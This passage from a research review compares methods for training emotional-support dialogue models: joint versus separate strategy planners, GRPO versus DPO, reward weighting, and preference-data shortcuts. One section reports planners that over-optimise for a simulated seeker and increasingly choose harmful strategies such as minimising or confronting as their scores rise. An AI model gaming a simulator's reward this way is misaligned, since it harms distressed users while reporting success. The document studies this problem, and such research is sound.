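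One model produces both parts, with one set of added weights for the trace and another for the reply. Training starts with the trace weights. A judge scores turns, and a value estimator learns each trace's value over the rest of the conversation. The target distribution multiplies each trace's probability under a supervised model by $\exp(Q/\tau)$, where $Q$ is the estimated value and $\tau$ a temperature. This has the same form as the joint optimum, with long-run value in place of the immediate reward. The model learns the distribution by imitating samples from it, not by policy gradient.

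The group-relative stage comes afterwards and trains only the reply. With the trace weights frozen, the model samples a trace $z$ and then a group of replies to it. Each reply $a$ receives a score

$$S(a) = U(a\mid x,z) - \sum_j \lambda_j\,\big[\,C_j(a) - \varepsilon_j\,\big]_+$$

where $U$ is the reply's usefulness, each cost $C_j$ measures a violation of a constraint that comes from the trace, and $\varepsilon_j$ is the amount of violation allowed. The brackets with a plus sign turn negative values into zero. Suppose there is one constraint, with a weight $\lambda$ of 2 and an allowance of 0.1. A reply with a usefulness of 0.8 and a cost of 0.3 scores 0.4. A less useful reply that stays within the allowance scores 0.6 and comes out ahead, because it does what the trace committed the model to do.

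All the replies in a group follow the same strategy, and the frozen weights stop updates to the wording from changing how the model chooses strategies. *DELTA* (2026), a multimodal counselling system, similarly applies GRPO only to the component that writes the reply and keeps the earlier stages fixed.

Zhang and colleagues compared EmoTrace with their own implementation of DecoupledESC, using the same small base model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They tested both on ESConv and on MESC, a dataset with video and audio.

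| Measure | Supervised on traces | DecoupledESC | EmoTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| MESC, strategy accuracy | 61.70 | 61.84 | 64.25 |
| MESC, word overlap with the human reply (ROUGE-L) | 17.40 | 18.20 | 19.21 |
| ESConv, strategy macro F1 | 39.24 | 40.96 | 42.73 |
| ESConv, helpfulness | 0.562 | 0.602 | 0.641 |

EmoTrace did better on every measure. The ESConv F1 scores are nearly twice those in DecoupledESC's own experiments, which suggests a different evaluation setup, so only the differences within the table are informative.

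Those differences don't come from policy gradients alone. On MESC, strategy F1 fell from 64.20 to 61.70 when Zhang and colleagues removed the value-guided stage, and to 62.80 when they instead removed the trace from the history. A DPO-trained model could keep such a trace too. The group-relative stage left strategy F1 unchanged by design and raised word overlap from 18.31 to 19.21. The judged value of eight-turn conversations stayed at 2.64, although the judge's input includes the reply. Either wording had little effect on the judge's scores, or the better overlap with human replies did not improve the conversations.

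### Turns with more than one strategy

Separate rewards inherit any fault in the strategy label. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2026) found two or more strategies in 17.7% of the 15,325 supporter turns in the full ESConv collection of 1,300 conversations. In one such turn, the supporter shares a struggle of their own, reassures the seeker, and then asks a question.

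A single label per turn can make a reasonable strategy look wrong. The best answer to the seeker who asked about staying motivated might be a self-disclosure followed by a question about what has worked for them. If the label is self-disclosure alone, a strategy pair trains the planner against asking the question, and a reward for matching the label gives no credit for it.

Zhu and colleagues let the model write a sequence of strategies, each followed by its part of the reply. Their GRPO reward compares the predicted sequence $s$ with the human one, $s^*$:

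$$R = 1 - \frac{\text{edits needed to turn } s \text{ into } s^*}{\text{length of the longer sequence}}$$

If the human used self-disclosure, affirmation and a question, but the model leaves out the affirmation, the output needs one edit and the reward is 0.67. An output in the wrong format gets 0. The version of the model that writes one strategy and its text at a time gets an extra point for stopping at the right moment.

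In the test set, 452 turns used several strategies. A model limited to one strategy per turn could not match any of these sequences exactly. The version that works one strategy at a time matched 0.44%, rising to 4.24% when it wrote out its reasoning first and 13.36% after GRPO. It still used several strategies in only 7.7% of its turns, far less often than the human supporters.

This reward does not score the wording, but GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in the output. If the right sequence comes with a clumsy reply, training makes both more likely. The measured effect on wording was small. For the same version, BLEU-4 fell from 3.88 to 3.71 and ROUGE-L rose from 20.23 to 20.38. Both measure overlap with the human reply.

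Zhu and colleagues also ran 130 conversations with GPT-5 as both the seeker and the judge of progress.

| Model | Conversations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| One strategy per turn | 13.85% |
| Several strategies, one at a time | 16.15% |
| With reasoning | 26.15% |
| With reasoning and GRPO | 40.00% |

Only the first difference isolates the use of several strategies, and it amounts to three conversations. The single-strategy model had neither reasoning nor GRPO, so the jump from 13.85% to 40.00% mostly reflects other changes. In the human evaluation, three annotators ranked 50 dialogues from each of three systems, with GPT-5 still playing the seeker. They preferred both multi-strategy systems to the single-strategy one. Their favourite was the one that writes the whole turn at once, although it had succeeded less often with the simulated seeker, in 34.62% of conversations.

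### The same reward with GRPO and DPO

None of these experiments holds the reward fixed while changing how the model learns from it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning*. Their voice model listens and speaks at the same time. They separate when to speak from what to say, and train only the timing.

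Training uses short windows of human conversation around moments when someone starts speaking, gives a brief sign of listening (a backchannel) or interrupts. The model generates four continuations per window. Each continuation's reward is a weighted sum of scores for starting on time, placing backchannels well and yielding after an interruption, minus penalties for unwanted patterns. The main system trains with GRPO, which uses all four rewards. The DPO variant pairs the continuations with the highest and lowest rewards and doesn't use the other two.

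| Test set and measure | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher, error in starting time | 0.81 s | **0.69 s** |
| Fisher, turns started | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Fisher, turns yielded | 93.6% | **98.7%** |
| Fisher, backchannels started | 91.4% | **97.8%** |
| Fisher, backchannels yielded | 71.4% | **100.0%** |
| Seamless, error in starting time | **1.00 s** | 1.03 s |
| Seamless, turns started | 95.1% | **98.0%** |
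| Seamless, turns yielded | 77.8% | **93.6%** |
| Seamless, backchannels started | 95.8% | **99.5%** |
| Seamless, backchannels yielded | 84.7% | **93.3%** |
| Full-Duplex-Bench v3, interruptions of the user (lower is better) | **4.0%** | 5.0% |
| Full-Duplex-Bench v3, turns yielded | 93.3% | **100.0%** |

GRPO did better on most measures, especially on yielding. DPO had a slightly smaller timing error on Seamless and interrupted users slightly less often on Full-Duplex-Bench. DPO's timing advantage may come partly from skipped cases, because the error is measured only on turns the model started, and the DPO model started fewer. Some of GRPO's wins are also uncertain. On Fisher, the 71.4% for yielded backchannels matches five out of seven, so the gap to 100% may reflect only two events.

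Li and colleagues attribute the result to the ranking information that DPO discards, which makes sense because DPO ignores two of the four samples. A list-based loss such as λ-DPO could use all four without a policy gradient, but they did not test one.

The choice of reward mattered at least as much as the training objective. Under GRPO with a learned reward model in place of the formula, the share of turns yielded on Seamless was 67.6%, compared with 77.8% under DPO with the formula. DPO with the formula, the better of the two rewards, also beat GRPO with the learned model on the other four Seamless measures. Both methods were trained on fresh samples and a single combined score, so the experiment doesn't test fixed human pairs or separate rewards for each stage.

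### Over-optimising for a simulated seeker

The main objection to training on rewards is that a planner may learn what scores well with a simulator rather than what helps people. *Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested four planners on price negotiation, persuasion and emotional support, all with language models playing the user and judging success. Two planners, PPDPP and TRIP, learn by reinforcement learning. GDP-Zero searches over possible continuations, and DPDP combines such a search with a learned policy. The table gives their preference bias (B) in emotional support for each underlying model.

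| Planner | GPT-4.1 | Llama-3 70B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, no planner | 1.38 | 1.54 | 0.73 |
| PPDPP | 1.61 | 1.95 | 0.80 |
| TRIP | 1.80 | 2.16 | 1.28 |
| GDP-Zero | 1.20 | 1.42 | 0.58 |
| DPDP | 1.32 | 1.38 | 0.55 |

Both planners trained by reinforcement learning were more biased than a plain prompt on all three models, while the two that use search were less biased. Lower bias did not always come with more varied choices. GDP-Zero on GPT-4.1 had a lower bias score (B) than the prompted model, but it spread its choices less evenly, with entropy falling from 1.32 to 0.61.

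To find the source of the bias, Huang and colleagues changed which model played the supporter, the seeker and the judge. Replacing the simulated seeker changed the planners' mix of strategies the most. In emotional support, similarity to the original mix fell to between 0.1 and 0.3, where 1 means identical, compared with roughly 0.5 to 0.7 when they replaced the supporter. A planner that had learned what helps distressed people in general should not depend so heavily on which model played the seeker. Giving the seekers varied personalities raised average bias scores, though the differences were not statistically significant.

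They then added harmful options to the list of strategies, including minimising the seeker's problem, interrupting, confronting and giving orders. Over ten rounds of training with GPT-4.1 as the simulator, the planners chose these options more and more often, and their measured success tended to rise. Special prompts made the models willing to carry out the harmful strategies, so the experiment shows what the reward encourages, not how often an ordinary system would behave this way.

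This evidence is strongest against systems whose reward depends on a simulated seeker's reaction. The strategy reward in Zhu and colleagues' system comes from human labels, and GOPO's planner copies a teacher's list, so an overly agreeable seeker affects their planners' training less. Preference pairs from simulated conversations, such as those in Chain-of-Strategy Optimization, can carry the same bias. However, a fixed dataset limits how much of the simulator's bias a model can learn, whereas a model that keeps sampling can keep finding new ways to get favorable reactions from it. Huang and colleagues did not test a planner trained with DPO, so how much that limit helps is unknown.

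### The trade-off inside the weights

Most systems with several rewards add them up before training. *EmoLLM* (2026), which trains a model to reason about emotions, takes a weighted sum of several scores for each turn and an emotional reward for the whole conversation, and gives GRPO only the total. A developer can see these weights, unlike the implicit ones behind a human label. But the total doesn't show which attribute raised or lowered it, so the training signal is ambiguous in the same way as a mixed pair.

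Normalisation can make the size of the gap between the weights irrelevant. Suppose a group contains only the curt self-disclosure and the warm question, and strategy has a weight of 0.51 against 0.49 for wording. The rewards are then 0.51 and 0.49, and subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation gives advantages of 1 and −1. Weights of 0.99 and 0.01 give the same advantages. In both cases, GRPO makes the curt words more likely and the warm ones less likely, as DPO would if an annotator chose the curt reply.

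*BalCapRL* (2026), on image captioning, proves that when rewards are summed before normalisation, different combinations with the same total give the same advantage, so the training signal loses the information about their trade-off. Liu and colleagues' remedy, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results. An output that is better than its rival on two rewards gets twice the advantage of one that is better on only one. In their tests on tool use, mathematics and programming, GDPO consistently outperformed GRPO.

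GDPO does not help when two attributes conflict completely. Liu and colleagues give an example of three outputs that earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, and argue that GDPO preserves the difference where GRPO gives no signal. But the two rewards produce exactly opposite advantages, which still add up to zero when weighted equally. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues more broadly that normalising rewards separately still weights them implicitly and lets conflicting preferences interfere with each other.

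Changing the weights may not change which objective the model mainly optimizes either. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than another, a model often optimizes mainly the easy one, whatever its weight. Giving the easier reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold worked better. For a supporter, this could mean counting warmth only if the strategy suits the moment. The warm question would then receive no reward, so kind words could not make up for a poor strategy. But if the warm question were in a group with the curt self-disclosure, the curt words would still become more likely, because one advantage applies to the whole output.

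Applying each reward only to its own stage avoids this, as long as someone can score the stages separately. A seeker reacts to the whole turn, so a reward that depends on that reaction can't be divided among the stages.

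## Where the positions part and what the evidence shows

The case for separate models rests largely on DecoupledESC, whose main comparison changes both the number of models and the preference pairs they train on. The joint model trained on pairs with all three kinds of rejected output, while each separate model trained on pairs built for a single decision. Some of the improvement could therefore come from better pairs rather than from using two models.

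### How much of the gain comes from separation

The joint model trained only on PsPr–NsNr pairs helps split the gain into two parts. Its difference from the full joint model shows the effect of choosing pairs, and its difference from separate DPO shows the effect of everything else. The shares in the last column are calculated from the scores that Zhang and colleagues published.

| Measure | Model | Joint, all pairs | Joint, PsPr–NsNr only | Separate DPO | Share of the gain from choosing pairs |
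|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (lower is better) | Llama | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 46% |
| B (lower is better) | Qwen | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 50% |
| Q_W | Llama | 24.00 | 26.69 | 27.10 | 87% |
| Q_W | Qwen | 22.25 | 25.60 | 27.09 | 69% |
| Q | Llama | 19.89 | 21.76 | 22.94 | 61% |
| Q | Qwen | 18.97 | 21.69 | 21.77 | 97% |
| Empathy | Llama | 2.41 | 2.38 | 2.64 | None |
| Empathy | Qwen | 2.36 | 2.34 | 2.54 | None |

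Choosing pairs accounts for about half of the fall in preference bias and most of the rise in strategy accuracy, but none of the rise in empathy. A developer who cares mainly about strategy could get much of the benefit by discarding some pairs, without training a second model.

These shares are rough. Llama has the larger share on Q_W but Qwen has the larger share on Q, which suggests a lot of noise. B is even noisier. Zhang and colleagues published the strategy strengths for their four random samples of 500 turns, which give B values of 0.36, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.48 for the same model. Scaled to the full test set, that spread implies a standard error of at least 0.05, while the steps in B in the table are between 0.04 and 0.07. Scoring every model on the same turns cancels some of this noise, but the true share could still be far from half.

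Part of the remaining gap was already present after supervised training, when the separate models' bias (B) was lower than the joint model's by 0.04 on Qwen and 0.03 on Llama. After DPO, their bias was lower than that of the joint model with selected pairs by 0.04 on Qwen and 0.07 on Llama. On Qwen, DPO reduced bias by the same amount (0.05) in both designs. The separate models' lead on Q_W shrank during DPO, from 2.05 points to 1.49 on Qwen and from 1.49 to 0.41 on Llama. Apart from Llama's bias, these figures give little sign that DPO in particular needs two models.

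The planner's lead under supervised training may come from the loss, which is usually averaged over all the tokens in an output. A strategy name takes up a few tokens, while the average supporter message has 112 characters, or roughly 25 tokens. A joint model is therefore trained mostly on wording, unlike a planner, which is trained only on strategy. If this explains the lead, giving the strategy tokens more weight in the joint loss could close the gap.

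Two differences in set-up also make the separate and joint designs harder to compare. Zhang and colleagues trained each model with its own LoRA adapter, a set of added weights, so the separate design has twice as many trained weights as the joint one. They used the same settings for every model in the supervised stage, but in the DPO stage they gave the planner a much lower learning rate and a higher $\beta$ than the joint model. Smaller updates might have protected the joint model's choice of strategy too.

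A fair test would train both designs on the same dialogues for the same number of updates, and search the same range of learning rates and values of $\beta$ for each. Doubling the size of the joint model's adapter would equalise the number of trained weights. The joint model should also get the cleanest available data, with PsPr–NsNr pairs for strategy and same-strategy pairs for wording. The separate models should keep their lead if shared weights are the problem, and lose most of it if the pairs are. Each version would need several training runs because the effects are small.

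### Whether the best strategy depends on who carries it out

Unlike a planner trained on human labels, a joint model can learn to avoid strategies it usually words badly. This advantage matters only if the best strategy for one writer is often wrong for another.

DecoupledESC's test with human strategies comes close to addressing this question. The table shows each generator's helpfulness scores, first with strategies from the planner at the same stage of training and then with the human supporter's strategies.

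| Generator | Planner's strategy | Human's strategy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, supervised | 2.11 | 2.37 | 0.26 |
| Qwen, after DPO | 2.02 | 2.67 | 0.65 |
| Llama, supervised | 1.95 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Llama, after DPO | 2.17 | 2.73 | 0.56 |

The human supporters chose strategies for replies they would write themselves, yet those strategies also worked better for all four generators than the planners' choices did. This counts against the strongest form of the argument for joint training, in which a strategy has hardly any value apart from its writer, but not against weaker forms. The planners often disagree with the human label, and many of those choices are probably mistakes that would make any writer's reply worse. The judge also saw the human reply, which favours the human's strategy.

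The size of the gain may depend on the generator. Let $R(p,g)$ be the average rating when planner $p$ chooses the strategies and generator $g$ writes the replies. For two planners and two generators, the dependence is

$$I = \big[R(p_1,g_1)-R(p_2,g_1)\big]-\big[R(p_1,g_2)-R(p_2,g_2)\big]$$

If $I$ is zero, switching planners gives the same gain with either generator. On Qwen, the gain was 0.26 before DPO and 0.65 after it, but both the planner and the generator had changed between the two stages, so the difference of 0.39 is not a reliable estimate of $I$. Even a reliable $I$ of 0.39 would not change the choice of planner, because the choice changes only when the two gains have opposite signs, and here both are positive.

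To measure this properly, an experiment could take strategies from human labels, DecoupledESC's planner and a joint model's own choices, and give each set to the same several generators, including one much larger than the rest. A more detailed version would drop the planners and have every generator write two replies under each of the eight strategies for 200 turns. Raters who had not seen the human reply would score them. Differences between the scores of two replies written by the same generator for the same turn and strategy would show how much the ratings vary by chance.

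If the same strategy usually ranked first for every generator, a developer could train one planner and upgrade the generator without retraining the planner. Wan and colleagues gave this as part of their case for a separate planner. If the top strategy often differed between generators by more than chance, the planner would need feedback on its own generator's replies. Either joint DPO or a reward for the whole reply can provide that feedback.

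### What the response pairs still mix

The two replies in each of DecoupledESC's response pairs share a strategy label but differ in more than the named error. People wrote all the chosen replies, and fine-tuned models wrote all the rejected ones. The chosen replies average 125 characters and the rejected ones 84. The chosen replies also exceed the 112-character average for ESConv's supporters, so the selection seems to have favoured longer human replies. In the pairs that Zhao and colleagues built, language models wrote both replies, and the average lengths are closer (29.4 against 23.2).

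In DecoupledESC's response pairs, crowdworkers always wrote the preferred reply and the model always wrote the rejected one. Any habit that distinguishes crowdworkers from the model can therefore raise the margin, even if it doesn't make a reply more comforting. In a published pair about a break-up, for example, the human reply opens with a lower-case "ah", while the model's reply uses standard capitalisation. Supervised training on ESConv has narrowed such differences, though, and another rejected reply reproduces a typical human misspelling, "your in a good place".

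Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how much a habit like this gives away. They study a shortcut for building preference data, in which a larger model always writes the chosen reply and a smaller one always writes the rejected reply, with no judge. Suppose a feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen source's replies and $p_r$ of the rejected source's, independently. Someone who guesses the label from that feature alone, and tosses a coin when both replies have it or both lack it, is right with probability

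$$\text{Acc} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

For example, if 40% of human replies and 10% of the model's replies open informally, choosing the informal reply is right in 36% of pairs and wrong in 6%. In the other 58%, the two replies do not differ on this feature, so the choice is a random guess. Overall, this method is right 65% of the time, and collecting more pairs from the same sources does not change that.

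An average can also hide a shortcut. If chosen replies were longer than rejected ones for suggestions but shorter for questions, length might not predict the label overall but still predict it within each strategy. A model given the strategy could exploit both patterns.

Curci and colleagues show that drawing replies from a pool of models weakens these shortcuts when each model's replies are chosen in some pairs and rejected in others. If a habit correlates with quality across the pool, as length might, some of the shortcut remains. Having many human contributors to ESConv does not weaken the shortcuts here, because human replies are always the chosen ones.

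Their experiments started from a general dataset in which many models wrote the replies and a language model ranked them. They then regenerated the replies, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for the chosen replies and a 0.6-billion-parameter one for the rejected replies. The original data improved the average performance of all six models trained on it. The regenerated data made three of them worse, and the other three either did not change or improved much less than with the original data. In a further test on OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model for which the dataset was designed, the original data raised the average of four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Data from a single pair of generators lowered it by 0.14 points on average across the five pairs tested.

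The models trained on single pairs appeared to be learning well, although their benchmark scores were worse than those of models trained on the original data. They gave the chosen reply the larger gain more often, with a difference of about 27%. Length explains only part of this. The larger Qwen3 model wrote the longer reply in 82% of pairs, but the chosen replies from two pairs of OLMo 2 models were longer less than half the time. Curci and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on formatting alone, such as bold text and headings, using replies to school maths problems. It ranked a randomly selected chosen reply above a randomly selected rejected one 83% of the time for an OLMo 2 pair with almost no length bias, and every time for another pair of models.

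Using nine models without a judge improved the average result over single pairs for three of the four models tested, most of all for Gemma-2-2B, where the gain rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points. The results were still well below those from the original data, so a judge or some other difference between the datasets also mattered. Curci and colleagues didn't alter the formatting directly to see whether performance recovered, and their tasks didn't include support conversations. The arithmetic of the shortcut applies to DecoupledESC, but it is unknown how much its generator relies on such shortcuts.

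A formula from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, describes what the generator would learn with unlimited training. Let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ be the distributions of chosen and rejected replies, drawn independently. The data then contain "$a$ beats $b$" in proportion to $\pi_w(a)\pi_l(b)$ and the reverse in proportion to $\pi_w(b)\pi_l(a)$. DPO's loss is lowest when each margin equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two, which gives

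$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose a habit appears in 30% of human replies and 20% of the model's, and nothing else differs. If the rejected replies come from the reference model and $\beta$ is 1, the trained model matches the human rate of 30%. At DecoupledESC's $\beta$ of 0.2, the exponent $1/\beta$ is 5, and the trained model uses the habit in 79% of its replies. One pass at a low learning rate stops far short of this, but it still moves the model in that direction on every difference between human and model writing, useful or not.

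The formula also explains why two studies seem to disagree about how much rejected outputs matter. Pan and colleagues found that improving the chosen replies raised a length-adjusted win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points, while changing only the rejected replies to widen the quality gap raised it by 0.8 to 1.4. In DecoupledESC, changing the mix of rejected outputs moved the joint models' Q_W by about three points, even though every chosen output was a PsPr. Under the formula, a rejected output matters when it resembles the chosen ones. A PsNr output shares the chosen strategy, so adding PsNr pairs brings the ratio for that strategy closer to 1 and weakens the preference for it.

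DPO may also do little more than continue supervised training. When a model generates its own new rejected replies throughout training, the gradient from those replies averages to zero while margins are small. The loss is then approximately a supervised loss on the chosen replies, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Pan and colleagues compared this form of DPO with further supervised training on the same chosen replies, and most benchmark scores were within one point. DecoupledESC differs in that its rejected replies are fixed and selected for their errors. A generator given extra supervised training on the chosen replies would still be a useful control, because some of the empathy that DPO added may come from more training to write like the better human supporters.

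The error named in a label may not be what the model learns from, either. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) labelled solutions to maths problems by whether they were correct. A single 4-billion-parameter model wrote both solutions in every pair, and an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on the pairs. The larger model scored 71.1% before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% afterwards, whichever combination of right and wrong answers the chosen and rejected solutions had. Its score rose even when the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one was right. Correctness therefore explained only a small part of the gain.

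Lee and colleagues then scored other pairs on five qualities of the reasoning, including whether each step followed from the one before. Training on the 5,000 pairs that differed most in a single quality worked about as well as training on all 16,500, and selecting pairs by the coherence of their steps worked most reliably. This doesn't isolate coherence as the cause, because pairs selected for one quality probably differed in the others too. The differences in all five qualities grew together when the researchers replaced the model that wrote the chosen responses with a stronger one.

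Lee and colleagues recommend a wide gap in ability between the two models that write the replies, since wider gaps improved results on science and code. But Curci and colleagues found problems with using a single pair of models. They can both be right, because a stronger model for the chosen replies adds more differences in quality, while a fixed pairing lets the models' stylistic habits predict which reply is labeled as preferred. Lee and colleagues did not compare their fixed pairings with a varied pool of models, so we can't tell from their results how much the fixed pairings hurt performance.

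For the support conversations, the easiest check is to train a classifier on only the length, punctuation and spelling of the replies. If it barely separates chosen from rejected replies, these features are little cause for concern. If it separates them well, a developer could next build pairs in which both replies come from the generator. DecoupledESC's generator already writes several replies under each human strategy, so the developer could pair a reply with none of the listed errors with a flawed one of similar length. If training on these pairs improves empathy as much as training on the human–model pairs, authorship was not the source of the gain.

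### What the scores measure

DecoupledESC's planner trains on the same kind of label that the accuracy scores use, so it can raise its scores by learning the habits of ESConv's crowdworkers. Nobody can tell whether a Q_W of 27 is poor, either, without knowing what a second trained supporter would score against the first one's labels. Having several supporters mark every acceptable strategy for each test turn would show how high a trained supporter can score.

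The scores for wording also mix attributes. GPT-4.1-mini's instructions for judging empathy combine emotional comfort with help in analysing the problem. A reply that lacks either one gets a 2, and most of the models average between 2 and 3. Two models could therefore get the same empathy score even if one only comforts and the other only analyses. The judge is also instructed to ignore length, but Zhang and colleagues don't report checking whether it does.

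With 100 replies per model, many of the differences are close to the smallest the test can detect. Zhang and colleagues published average scores but not their spread. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, chance could produce a difference of up to about 0.22 between two models. Separate DPO scored higher than the full joint model in empathy by 0.18 on Qwen and 0.23 on Llama. Detecting a difference of 0.07 would take about 1,000 replies per model. The test set has enough turns for that, and scoring both models on the same turns would reduce the number needed.

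Human ratings are uncertain too. When three people compared 100 of Zhao and colleagues' preference pairs, their agreement (kappa) was 0.67 on strategy, 0.61 on empathy, 0.55 on information and 0.49 on how human the reply seemed. The shares of wins, losses and ties imply that two raters gave the same verdict about 82% of the time on strategy, 75% on empathy and 67% on how human the reply seemed. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness or close calls, which more raters would average out. But some of it probably arises because people want different things from a supporter, and averaging the ratings hides those differences.

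Model size also limits the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether their result holds at 70 billion. The answer may depend on why joint training causes problems. If a small adapter has too little capacity for updates to both strategy and wording, a larger adapter or model should reduce the problem. If the pairs don't determine how much each attribute counts, training a larger model on them won't resolve the ambiguity. Repeating the comparison of joint and separate training at several sizes would help distinguish these explanations, and starting with a larger adapter would take little compute.

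None of these scores measures whether a distressed person feels better. ESConv's seekers rated the intensity of their emotion before and after each conversation, and the seeker who had lost the motivation to work went from 3 to 1. A trial could randomly assign people to a joint or a separate model and collect the same two ratings. The trial would need about 400 people per model to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2, if the changes in rating had a standard deviation of 1. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their model for real counselling without qualified supervision, so the trial would need professionals present.
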